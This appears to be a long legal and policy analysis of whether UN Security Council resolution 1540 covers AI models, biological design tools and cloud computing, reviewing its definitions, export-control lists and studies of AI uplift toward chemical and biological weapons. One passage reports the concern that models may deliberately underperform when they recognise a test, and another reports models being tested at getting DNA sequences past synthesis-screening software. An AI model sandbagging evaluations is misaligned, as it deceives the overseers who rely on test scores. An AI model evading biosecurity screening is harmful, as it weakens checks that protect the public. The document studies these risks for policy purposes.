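# Amending Security Council resolution 1540 to cover software, AI models and cloud services

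## What resolution 1540 requires of states

United Nations Security Council resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (weapons of mass destruction) away from terrorists and other private actors. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council's fifteen members bind all member states when they find a threat to the peace. The resolution was not written with artificial intelligence in mind. Some authors now want the Council to amend it to cover software, AI models and cloud services that could help somebody build such a weapon. Others think the present wording already covers them, and still others would prefer that the Council stay out of the subject. The official text, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, is short, with a preamble, twelve numbered paragraphs and a footnote.

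### Why the Council adopted it

The Security Council adopted the resolution in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, according to the Stimson Center (2024), a research institute in Washington. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had used the network to sell equipment for enriching uranium to Libya, Iran and North Korea. After the attacks, governments feared that a private group would use a weapon of mass destruction if it could get one. Khan's sales showed that private dealers could supply much of what a nuclear programme needs.

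Existing law dealt mostly with governments. In *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a legal analysis for the London institute Chatham House, Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004) found that the three main treaties (the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention) did not deal adequately with private persons or with missiles and related materials. The chemical convention, however, already required its parties to prohibit people and companies under their jurisdiction from doing anything it prohibited the state from doing. But a treaty binds only the states that join it. In 2004 the UN had 191 members, while the chemical convention had 164 parties and the biological one 151, and India, Israel and Pakistan had not joined the nuclear treaty. A Chapter VII resolution could bind every UN member at once, without years of negotiation.

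President George W. Bush announced the plan in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2003. According to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, a US draft then circulated for months among the five permanent members, who can each veto a resolution, before the ten elected members joined the discussion. On 22 April 2004 the Council held an unusual public debate on the draft, and more than thirty states from outside the Council spoke. Six days later all fifteen members voted in favour. The United Nations' press release on the vote, *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004), reports that France, Chile and Spain supported the resolution because the Council had to fill a gap in the law, while Russia stressed the black market in weapons and materials. Although Pakistan voted in favour, its ambassador,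 Munir Akram, insisted that the Council could not legislate for the world, an objection that any amendment is likely to revive.

### What paragraphs 1 to 3 demand

Paragraph 1 bars governments from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Means of delivery are, roughly, missiles and drones built to carry such weapons.

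Paragraph 2 requires each state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid any non-state actor to do any of those seven things. The laws must also forbid attempting them, taking part as an accomplice, assisting and financing. The phrase "in particular for terrorist purposes" makes terrorism the main concern but not a condition, so a state must also forbid a collector or a profiteer to own a nerve-agent shell. The paragraph does not restrict the form that assistance may take. It also does not mention punishment, although the British ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, told the Council that states would have to criminalise support for anyone seeking such weapons, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting.

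Paragraph 3 is the longest. States must establish "domestic controls to prevent the proliferation" of the weapons and their means of delivery, and these must include "appropriate controls over related materials". Four sub-paragraphs set out what that involves:

- (a) States must keep account of the items and keep them secure, whether somebody is producing, using, storing or transporting them.
- (b) They must protect the items physically, which in practice means guards, locks and fences.
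- (c) They must run border controls and police work that can detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering. A broker arranges a deal between other parties and may never handle the goods.
- (d) They must control exports, including goods that only pass through the country or leave it a second time. The controls extend to funds and services connected with an export, such as financing and transport, and to the end user, the person who finally receives the item. Breaches must carry criminal or civil penalties.

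Paragraphs 1 and 2 cover only the weapons and their means of delivery. Paragraph 3 also covers related materials, meaning the ingredients, tools and know-how. For example, chemical plants use corrosion-resistant reactor vessels, which Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst mention as an item on the export-control list of the Australia Group, whose member states coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods. Paragraph 2 does not prohibit a firm from owning such a vessel unless the firm is trying to make a weapon or helping somebody who is. But paragraph 3 requires the state to see that the vessel is secure and to regulate its export. Adding AI models to the definition of related materials would therefore require states to control them, without changing the prohibition on what private persons may make or possess. The only other numbered paragraph that mentions related materials is paragraph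 10, where the Council merely "calls upon" states to cooperate against trafficking.

In another respect, paragraph 3 is the broadest of the three, because its controls cover more than non-state actors. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read it as requiring a state to account for and protect these items whoever holds them, including those in its own arsenals and industries.

The resolution is less clear about how strict the measures must be. It repeatedly uses the words "appropriate" and "effective", which the Council did not define. Akram said the sponsors had assured Pakistan that they did not mean to prescribe specific legislation. States therefore have considerable discretion, and two states with very different laws can both claim to comply.

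Most provisions after paragraph 3 are requests, marked by "calls upon" or "invites", rather than binding obligations, which the Council introduces with "decides". The Council asked states to draw up control lists where they need them (paragraph 6), to help countries that lack laws, experience or money (paragraph 7), and to inform industry and the public of their obligations (paragraph 8). Paragraph 5, however, is binding. It bars any interpretation of the resolution that would alter the rights and obligations of parties to the three treaties, or the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

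### The three definitions

The Council defined three terms in a footnote, "for the purpose of this resolution only". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst note that such a footnote is unusual in a Council decision, and that the negotiators had trouble with the definitions.

A non-state actor is any "individual or entity" that is "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" when it engages in activities within the resolution's scope. The preamble mentions the terrorists on the UN's lists, but only as examples. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read the definition as wide enough to cover ordinary commercial companies, such as a firm that transports chemical weapons without government authorisation. The test is whether the state has lawfully authorised the activity, so a licensed defence contractor becomes a non-state actor when it makes sales its licence does not cover.

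Means of delivery are "missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems" that can deliver one of the weapons and "are specially designed for such use". Earlier drafts had covered systems *intended* for such use. The change protects the legitimate trade in rockets and drones, though Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst take the final phrase to include equipment modified for the purpose. On their reading, the definition covers a crop-spraying drone rebuilt to spread anthrax but not an off-the-shelf one. Pakistan asked in the debate who would judge what a system was designed for, and the resolution does not assign that judgment to anyone.

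Related materials are "materials, equipment and technology" that are "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or entered on a state's own control list, and that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use the weapons and their means of delivery. An item must therefore be covered by a treaty, arrangement or national list, and it must be capable of serving a weapons programme. Dual-use goods (those with both civilian and weapons uses) easily meet the capability requirement, because it ignores the owner's purpose. The coverage requirement is narrower, since it excludes any item that has not been listed, however useful it might be to a weapon-maker.

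The "arrangements" in the resolution's footnote include voluntary groups of exporting states that agree on common control lists, such as the Australia Group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and, for missiles, the Missile Technology Control Regime. In 2004 each had forty members or fewer. Pakistan told the Council that nobody could impose the lists of these closed groups on states outside them. The footnote does not settle the point, because it refers to "relevant" arrangements without adding that a state must have joined them. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the 1540 Committee, which oversees the resolution, neither endorses nor requires any particular list, and each state may adopt the lists it considers appropriate. An item can therefore need an export licence in one country but not in another, while both governments believe that they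 apply the same definition.

### The Committee, its experts and the matrices

The Council created the 1540 Committee in paragraph 4 of the resolution (paragraph 9 in the 2004 press release, which orders the paragraphs differently). All fifteen Council members sit on it, and it works by consensus. It is not a sanctions committee, and it does not investigate or prosecute violations. If a state refuses to cooperate, the Committee can do little beyond reporting it to the Council. The resolution does not authorise force, and Britain said in the debate of 22 April that any enforcement would need a new Council decision.

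A Group of Experts with up to nine members does much of the detailed work. The UN Secretary-General appoints the experts once the Committee has approved them. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an organisation that follows the Council's work, counted six in post in March 2026. The experts cannot act on their proposals until the Committee approves them by a no-objection procedure, so any one Committee member can block a proposal.

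For each UN member, the experts keep a matrix, a long form whose fields correspond to elements of the resolution. They fill it in mainly from the state's own reports, adding other official government information. The Committee then approves the matrix and publishes it if the state consents. By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least a first report. An "X" in a field means that the Committee has found a relevant measure, and a question mark means that the reference is incomplete or may not be relevant. The United Nations' *1540 Matrices* page states that even an "X" does not show that the state has fully met the obligation, and that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance.

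The best-known figure about the resolution comes from the Committee's 2022 review, which put implementation worldwide at 56 per cent, about six points higher than in 2016. As the Stimson Center explains, this is the share of matrix fields with an entry, added up over all countries. It shows how much law states have reported but does not measure how well the law works. The experts are now updating the matrices for the Committee's next comprehensive review. States had until the end of May 2026 to send in new information, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

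The Committee's mandate was initially two years. The Council extended it through resolutions 1673 (2006), 1810 (2008), 1977 (2011), 2572 (2021), 2622 (2022) and 2663 (2022). Resolution 2325 (2016), which followed an earlier comprehensive review, did not change the term. The present mandate runs to 30 November 2032, as the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022) confirms; one Arms Control Association page mistakenly gives 2033. The Committee must complete a comprehensive review before December 2027 and another before the mandate ends. Some of the later resolutions add wording on science and technology, but none rewrites paragraphs 1 to 3 or the three definitions, so the 2004 obligations keep their original wording.

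### How an AI model reaches a user

The proposed amendments concern things that can cross a border without a shipment. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a program uses to turn a request into an answer. The model may be a general chatbot or a biological design tool, which learns from data such as protein or genome sequences and predicts or designs new ones. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy of such an open-weight model can run it, retrain it and pass it on, and the developer has no practical way to recall it. Other developers keep the weights on computers they control and offer the model as an online service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Users send requests and receive answers without ever holding the weights, and the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Users can also rent processing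 power in a cloud provider's data centres, either to train a new model or to run one that somebody else has published. The customer decides what runs on the provider's machines, and the provider may know little more than how much computing it has sold.

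## Which software, AI models and cloud services the present text covers

Resolution 1540 does not mention software, algorithms, artificial intelligence or cloud computing. Whether it covers them depends mostly on how its footnote defines "means of delivery" and "related materials". Paragraph 3 covers some software because supplier arrangements, such as the Australia Group, have already listed it. Published biological design tools, the weights of general language models and ordinary cloud rental mostly fall outside the resolution. This gap is real but smaller than suggested by two authors who examined the resolution's scope and want the Council to widen it.

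### Two readings that leave AI out

Beatrice Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that the resolution cannot be read to include AI "without substantial legal amendment". She says the Council wrote it for physical, traceable goods such as fissile material, toxins, centrifuges and missiles, whereas software can be copied and sent abroad in seconds. She argues that AI is not a means of delivery, because it does not disperse anything and only improves the systems that do. Nor does she consider it a related material, a category she says has always meant things like precursors, toxins and specialised equipment. She adds that states have never treated AI systems as covered by the resolution.

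Much of Nicolini's evidence concerns a different problem, because she studies "AI-enabled weapons", meaning any weapon or system that relies on AI for targeting, navigation, surveillance or other critical functions. She expressly sets aside the help that AI might give to someone making or dispersing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, although that is the subject of resolution 1540. Her main example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that may have selected and attacked targets in Libya in 2020 without human control, according to a contested report by a UN panel. She correctly notes that the incident fell outside the resolution, but this was because the drone carried a conventional explosive, so a version steered by a human pilot would have fallen outside it too.

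Clara Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, takes a position in between. She argues that an AI system counts as a means of delivery if it is autonomous and designed to deliver one of the weapons, and that every provision of the resolution then applies to it. Dual-use AI, which has both peaceful and harmful applications, "seem[s] to be excluded", because she reads all the provisions as concerning applications with a "specific, hence not dual, purpose". Punzi also discusses whether generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction, for example by flooding a society with convincing falsehoods. The present text does not support that idea, because it covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

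### Means of delivery

Punzi and Nicolini disagree less than they seem to. Punzi is right about the complete machine, since a drone built to spread nerve agent fits the footnote's definition however it steers. Nicolini is right about the guidance program alone, which cannot deliver anything until somebody installs it in an aircraft.

How narrow the term is depends on how one reads the condition that a system be "specially designed" for such use, a phrase the Council did not explain. Under the strict definition in the Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), a piece of equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. The annex uses "designed or modified" for items that suit a particular application but can serve others, and "usable in" and "capable of" for anything suitable, whether or not it has been adapted.

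The Council did not adopt this vocabulary. If a court used the annex's meaning anyway, the definition might exclude the rebuilt crop-sprayer that Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's reading covers, as long as it could still spray crops. Neither reading covers an off-the-shelf autopilot.

### Related materials and the control lists

The UN Security Council defined related materials more loosely, as listed materials, equipment or technology that "could be used" for the weapons or their means of delivery. That phrase resembles the annex's widest terms and does not exclude dual-use items. The supplier arrangements list many such items, as the title of the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) shows. Punzi's objection therefore has some force for paragraphs 1 and 2, which concern the weapons and purpose-built delivery systems, but none for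 paragraph 3.

Nicolini's argument from silence has a similar weakness. The resolution does not mention centrifuges, fermenters or chemical precursors either, though she treats them as the core of what it covers. They are covered because a treaty or arrangement lists them, and software can be covered in the same way. Nicolini notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, has tried to regulate software for breaking into computers, and that the European Union's dual-use rules cover some surveillance, encryption and cyber tools. She objects that neither deals adequately with AI, but that is an objection to what the lists contain.

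The missile list has thirty software entries, spread over fourteen of the seventeen items now in use. One entry covers software specially designed or modified for running factories that make rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Another covers programs that make several subsystems of such a rocket or drone work together. A separate item deals with modelling, simulation and design integration. The web page *Classification Details* reproduces a US list entry on the same subject, which covers software "specially designed" for modelling, simulation or design integration of missiles or certain subsystems. These descriptions depend on what a program is for, so a missile simulator built on a neural network would fit as well as a conventional one.

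Much less software is controlled for chemical weapons. The Australia Group controls software only where an entry specifically indicates it, and the only software its chemical equipment list names is the dedicated software of toxic gas monitors. The list has no entry for programs that design toxic molecules or plan how to make them. The group's controls on technology are much broader. To the extent that national law permits, they cover specific information needed to develop, produce or use chemical warfare agents, listed precursors or listed equipment. They apply to transfers in any form, including faxes, telephone calls, electronic messages and oral assistance. An unpublished production route for a nerve agent is controlled technology even if one chemist reads it to another over the phone.

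The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) also covers software, and a biological program that matches one of its entries falls within the resolution's definition. Military lists can describe the AI tools that worry drafters even more closely. The 2009 version of the EU's *List of Defence-Related Products* included software that determines the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A model trained to predict how a cloud of nerve agent would drift through a city fits that description.

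Governments turn these lists into law. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) applies directly in every member state and implements controls agreed in four supplier arrangements and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the list's latest changes, apart from some editorial ones, to decisions in those arrangements, and cites the missile annex of March 2024. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) prints a code letter beneath each entry that comes from an arrangement to show which one. In Kenya, *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026) expressly includes software and technology in its definition of dual-use goods.

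A government that wanted fewer duties could argue, though weakly, that the Council left listed software out, because the resolution's footnote includes "technology" but not "software", and the missile annex treats the two as separate categories. But the Council defined its terms "for the purpose of this resolution only", without importing the annex's vocabulary, and in ordinary usage software is a kind of technology. It would also be odd for the Council to refer to the arrangements' lists while silently dropping a whole category from them. Still, adding "software" to the footnote would remove the doubt.

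A bigger obstacle is that both the missile annex and the chemical list exempt software and technology "in the public domain", meaning released without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright does not count as such a restriction. The exemption would exclude many open-weight models and published design tools from control even if an entry described them, although a licence that forbids passing the file on might keep it under control. The Missile Technology Control Regime limits its software exemption to general-purpose, mass-market programs, so a specialised missile simulator stays controlled even if its developer gives it away. The chemical list has no such limit. Resolution 1540 itself has no public-domain exemption, and a state can put published software on its own control list.

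### How to interpret a Council resolution

Governments that disagree about the definitions can look to the International Court of Justice for a method. In 2008 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was lawful, which required the Court to interpret a Council resolution on Kosovo. The Court wrote in *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010) that the rules for interpreting treaties "may provide guidance" in interpreting Council resolutions. Those rules start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The Court's advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight.

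The Court added that a resolution differs from a treaty because a single body votes on it and it can bind states that had no part in writing it. An interpreter may therefore also need to examine what Council members said when they adopted the resolution, other Council resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of UN organs and affected states.

Applying the method to resolution 1540 gives a fairly clear answer for listed software and a much less helpful one for general AI models. The ordinary meaning of "technology" is wide, but the listing requirement limits it. The preamble supports both broad and narrow readings, since the Council wanted to prevent proliferation "in all its aspects" without hampering peaceful cooperation in technology. The 2004 debate favours a narrow reading, because Pakistan said the sponsors had assured it that they were not prescribing specific legislation.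 The European, British and US lists and the Kenyan bill show that governments treat software as something to control. If Nicolini is right that states have never treated AI systems as covered, that counts against stretching the definition to unlisted models, but a listed program that uses AI would still be listed.

### What the later resolutions say about technology

The Council has returned to technology several times since 2004. The legal force of each passage depends on its verb and on whether it is in the preamble or an operative paragraph. As in the 2004 text, "decides" introduces an obligation and "calls upon" a request. "Encourages" also introduces a request. The preamble itself creates no obligations, but it can help interpret the paragraphs that do.

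Resolution 1977 (2011) introduced the subject of intangible transfers, in which somebody passes on know-how or software without a physical shipment, for example by e-mail, download or teaching. Its preamble, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of 1540 Committee for 10 Years* (2011), emphasises that states need to control access to "intangible transfers of technology", as well as to information that "could be used" for the weapons. None of the 23 numbered paragraphs mentions intangible transfers or such information.

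Five years later the Council adopted resolution 2325, which the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2325 (2016)* (2016) prints in full. Paragraph 13 "encourages" states to control intangible transfers and such information, "as appropriate". This is the strongest wording on intangible transfers in the three resolutions, but it is still only a request. Paragraph 7 "calls upon" states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when they implement resolution 1540, and paragraph 8 asks the 1540 Committee to take note of how non-state actors might use those advances.

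Resolution 2663 is weaker on this point. The Council adopted it unanimously on 30 November 2022 (UN Security Council, *Resolution 2663 (2022)*, 2022) and moved intangible transfers back into the preamble. Paragraph 14 again only "calls upon" states to take scientific and technical advances into account. Punzi cites paragraphs 14 and 15, together with paragraphs 7 and 8 of the 2016 resolution, as expressions of grave concern. That description is fair, but none of the four paragraphs obliges a state to control anything.

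A government could use this record to argue either way. If paragraph 3 already required controls on intangible transfers, the Council would hardly have needed to "encourage" them in 2016, so perhaps they are optional. But the Council also asked states to consider new technology "in their implementation of resolution 1540", which suggests that the 2004 duties were not limited to the technology of that time. Two permanent members made similar points when the Council adopted the 2016 text. Britain's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said it highlighted the need for the 1540 regime to advance as new technologies emerged, and the Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, drew attention to its appeal on science and technology.

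The two arguments can be reconciled. Paragraph 3 obliges states to control *listed* technology and makes no exception for technology sent by e-mail. The 2016 request also covers unlisted information that "could be used" for the weapons, which the Council has only ever encouraged states to control. This reading leaves no paragraph redundant, though a sceptical government need not accept it.

### Six cases

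The table shows how the 2004 text applies to six items a drafter is likely to encounter. "Covered" means the resolution obliges states to act, whether or not they have done so.

| Item | Paragraph that applies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-design software on a control list | 3, as a related material | Covered |
| Listed software for controlling production equipment | 3, as a related material | Covered |
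| A published biological design tool | 3 only if a list names it and no publication exemption applies; 2 if somebody uses or supplies it for a weapon | Mostly uncovered |
| The weights of a general language model | 3 only if a list names them; 2 as above | Uncovered as an item |
| Rented computing | 2 if the provider assists a weapons effort; 3(d) only for services connected with exporting listed items | Uncovered as an ordinary service |
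| A chatbot's answer to a weapons question | 3(d) if it transfers listed, unpublished technology abroad; 2 if it amounts to assistance | Partly covered |

Paragraph 2 appears in four of the rows because it applies whatever tools are used. States must forbid any non-state actor to develop one of the weapons or to assist somebody who does, whether the means of assistance is a reactor vessel, a program or a server. Every state must therefore prohibit using a free online tool to design a pathogen for an attack, but the tool itself remains legal to own and share. The resolution does not specify how much a supplier must know before its help counts as assistance. Paragraph 2 refers to "national procedures", and criminal law commonly requires an accomplice to have some knowledge of the plan. Somebody who posts a design tool for all biologists, with no idea that one of them is planning an attack,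 is unlikely to meet that test.

Model weights do not fit the arrangements' categories well. The missile annex and the chemical list both define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, but weights are numbers that a program reads. They might instead count as "technical data", a form of technology, since the missile annex includes models, algorithms and tables among its examples. But the examples also include blueprints and manuals, so "models" probably means engineering models. Technology must also be *specific* information required for a particular product. A general language model trained on a large part of the public internet does not meet that condition merely because it can answer questions about rockets. The case would be stronger for weights retrained on unpublished missile data.

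A customer who rents computing power doesn't receive anything that a control list could describe. Paragraph 3(d) mentions only services related to the export of listed items, such as financing and transport, which do not include selling processor time to a chemistry start-up. Paragraph 1 bars states from giving "any form of support", so it applies if the provider is a government body and knows that its customer is trying to build a weapon.

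The hardest cloud case is one where a provider keeps a listed program on its own servers and lets foreign customers run it remotely. The Australia Group defines export as "an actual shipment or transmission" of a controlled item out of the country. The customer receives only the program's results, so under that definition the provider may not have exported the software. The results might count as controlled technology if they are specific enough. The missile annex does not define export, and national laws may differ.

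Whether the present text covers a chatbot's answer depends partly on what the answer contains. Suppose a user abroad asks one how to produce a nerve agent. If the answer repeats published chemistry, the public-domain exemption applies, so export controls do not apply. If it contains specific, unpublished information necessary for production, it meets the Australia Group's definition of technology, and sending it across the border meets the group's definition of an export. The developer could then have exported controlled technology without any employee seeing the exchange. If the user is in the same country as the developer, there is no export and paragraph 3(d) does not apply. The answer could still count as assistance under paragraph 2, with the same uncertainty about knowledge. The prohibition would apply to the company, since a non-state actor must be an "individual or entity" and a chatbot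 is a product.

### Missing coverage and weak enforcement

Nicolini also makes a good argument about enforcement, which the objections to her reading of the definitions do not affect. Non-proliferation controls rely on customs inspections, satellite images and stock accounts, and none of these detects a download. She writes that even a broad interpretation of the resolution would leave it without the tools to regulate intangible technology. This argument applies fully to the missile-design software in the first row of the table, which paragraph 3 already covers, and it would apply just as much to AI models if the Council added them.

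Enforcement was uneven even for physical goods when the Committee reviewed it in 2016. King's College London's *UNSC adopts resolution 2325 (2016) after comprehensive review of UNSCR1540 (2004)* reports that the review found "there remains more to be done" and called full implementation a long-term task. According to the United Nations, the review also found uneven progress between regions and a lack of progress in securing materials related to chemical and biological threats. Brian Finlay of the Stimson Center told the Council that nine experts could not keep pace with 193 member states and a changing threat, and mentioned illicit intangible transfers among the new dangers. In paragraph 14 of resolution 2325, the Council was still calling on some states to start developing a control list, twelve years after it had first asked. Without one, exporters cannot easily learn that a simulation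 program needs a licence, and customs officers have nothing to check it against.

New wording from the Council would not help much in such a country, which first needs a list, a licensing office and people who understand software. But even a state that fully carries out paragraph 3 can leave published design tools, general model weights and ordinary cloud rental uncontrolled, because no list it must apply includes them. Adding an entry to a list does not require a Council vote, so even this gap does not by itself prove that the resolution needs amending.

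Some states go beyond paragraph 3 by also controlling unlisted items. Kenya's bill provides for "end-use control" over any item, software or technology not on the national list when there are concerns about weapons of mass destruction or their means of delivery. Lawyers call this a catch-all control, and it could apply to a model or program that no list describes. It works best when the exporter knows the buyer, or when the authorities do and can warn the exporter, but a developer who posts weights for anyone to download usually doesn't know who is downloading them.

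## How much AI helps non-state actors towards weapons of mass destruction

The gap in resolution 1540 matters only if uncontrolled AI models and design tools would bring a non-state actor closer to a weapon. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available resources, such as internet search. In the trials of 2025 and 2026, language models made novices far better at answering biology questions but did not clearly help them finish laboratory work. People with scientific training may gain more, but fewer studies have tested them.

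### Laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

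Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The result is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate, so the models could have seriously hindered people or helped them considerably. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

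The AI group did make more progress along the way. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of its members succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models were weaker at analysing DNA sequences, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

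Most specialists had expected a larger effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology. On average, they forecast a success rate of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without, according to Hong and colleagues. They had some reason to expect this from test scores. OpenAI's o3 model had already outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. But experts wrote those questions, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

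*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a particular peptide. The pilot had about ten participants, too few to settle how much AI helps.

### Questions and plans on a screen

AI helped much more when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight tests relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, they beat experts who had only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than novices did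 using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

The study was small and only partly randomised, since ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order. Still, the effect is large enough that neither problem is likely to explain it. It is less clear how much the effect matters for weapons, because answering test questions correctly is only a small part of a weapons programme.

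A much larger study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights comes closer to what an attacker would do, and its results are less alarming. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group used only the internet, another used a then-unreleased model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. An improvement counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who started from scratch and for people who revised a plan.

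Only the radiological scenario met that standard. The biological scenario showed the least uplift, and in the chemical scenario the model improved the operational side of revised plans but not the science. Yet experts judged the model's instruction expert-level or better in 69 per cent of the chemical cases they rated and 19 per cent of the biological ones. Expert-level instruction was therefore not enough to produce materially better plans than the internet did.

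The one confirmed effect concerns radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and which resolution 1540 does not name. Participants in the nuclear scenario planned how to obtain nuclear material and smuggle it across a border, but not how to build a bomb, so that scenario has limited value as evidence.

Older studies are now mainly of historical interest. In a RAND Corporation experiment published in 2024 and mentioned by Gupta and colleagues, teams with a language model planned biological attacks no better than teams without one, but the models dated from the summer of 2023.

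### What developers report about their own models

AI developers publish test results in "system cards" released with new models, and many also have safety frameworks that tie stricter safeguards to certain levels of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares several of these documents and finds the evidence on biological uplift "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". In 2026, one developer kept its model's "High" risk rating while describing the biological uplift as "modest". The two can be consistent, because a developer may apply strict safeguards before it is sure they are needed. The paper also warns that a model may perform below its real ability when it recognises a test, which would make a reassuring score unreliable.

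Trained biologists appear to gain more than the novices did in the laboratory. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training scored an average of 0.64 with AI help and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. But none of their plans was fully viable.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is the fullest recent account for open-weight models. It compares the company's own model, Beam, with twelve others. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens of biosecurity concern, all thirteen scored between 48.3 and 61 per cent. A score of 31 per cent is above the median for expert biologists. On a multiple-choice test of weapons-related chemistry knowledge, Beam scored 62.4 per cent, towards the lower end of the group.

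Reflection rates Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited", meaning the model adds no material risk compared with similar open-weight models. This standard is flawed because each release raises the baseline for the next, so the danger could grow much larger over a long series of models that are each rated "Limited".

Reflection also ran a planning trial with twenty people who had no scientific education. They had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Seventeen scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift. The scores do suggest that complete beginners make little progress in five hours with either model.

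### Biological design tools

None of these trials was designed to measure what a biological design tool adds, so the evidence on such tools is indirect. Some of it comes from general models that have begun to do similar work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Mythos scored above the 75th percentile of human participants at designing biological sequences for a given function, and at the 90th percentile at predicting what a sequence does. Anthropic called the result an early indicator of a higher risk level, and "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching it.

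General models can also operate specialised software for people who could not use it themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, meaning models that carry out multi-step tasks with software, can increasingly run some design workflows on their own. This also lets experts test many more designs, which GovAI expects to matter most for sophisticated groups.

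Reflection's tests support the first point. Eleven of the thirteen open-weight models, working as agents, solved all ten problems in a DNA design task at least once. They did worse at getting sequences past the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, where the best model averaged 46.2 per cent and Beam 27.9 per cent. Both tasks used only ten sequences. The results show that models can do some of the computer work, but the tests did not cover laboratory work, since nobody ordered or made any DNA.

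### The sceptics' case and the reply

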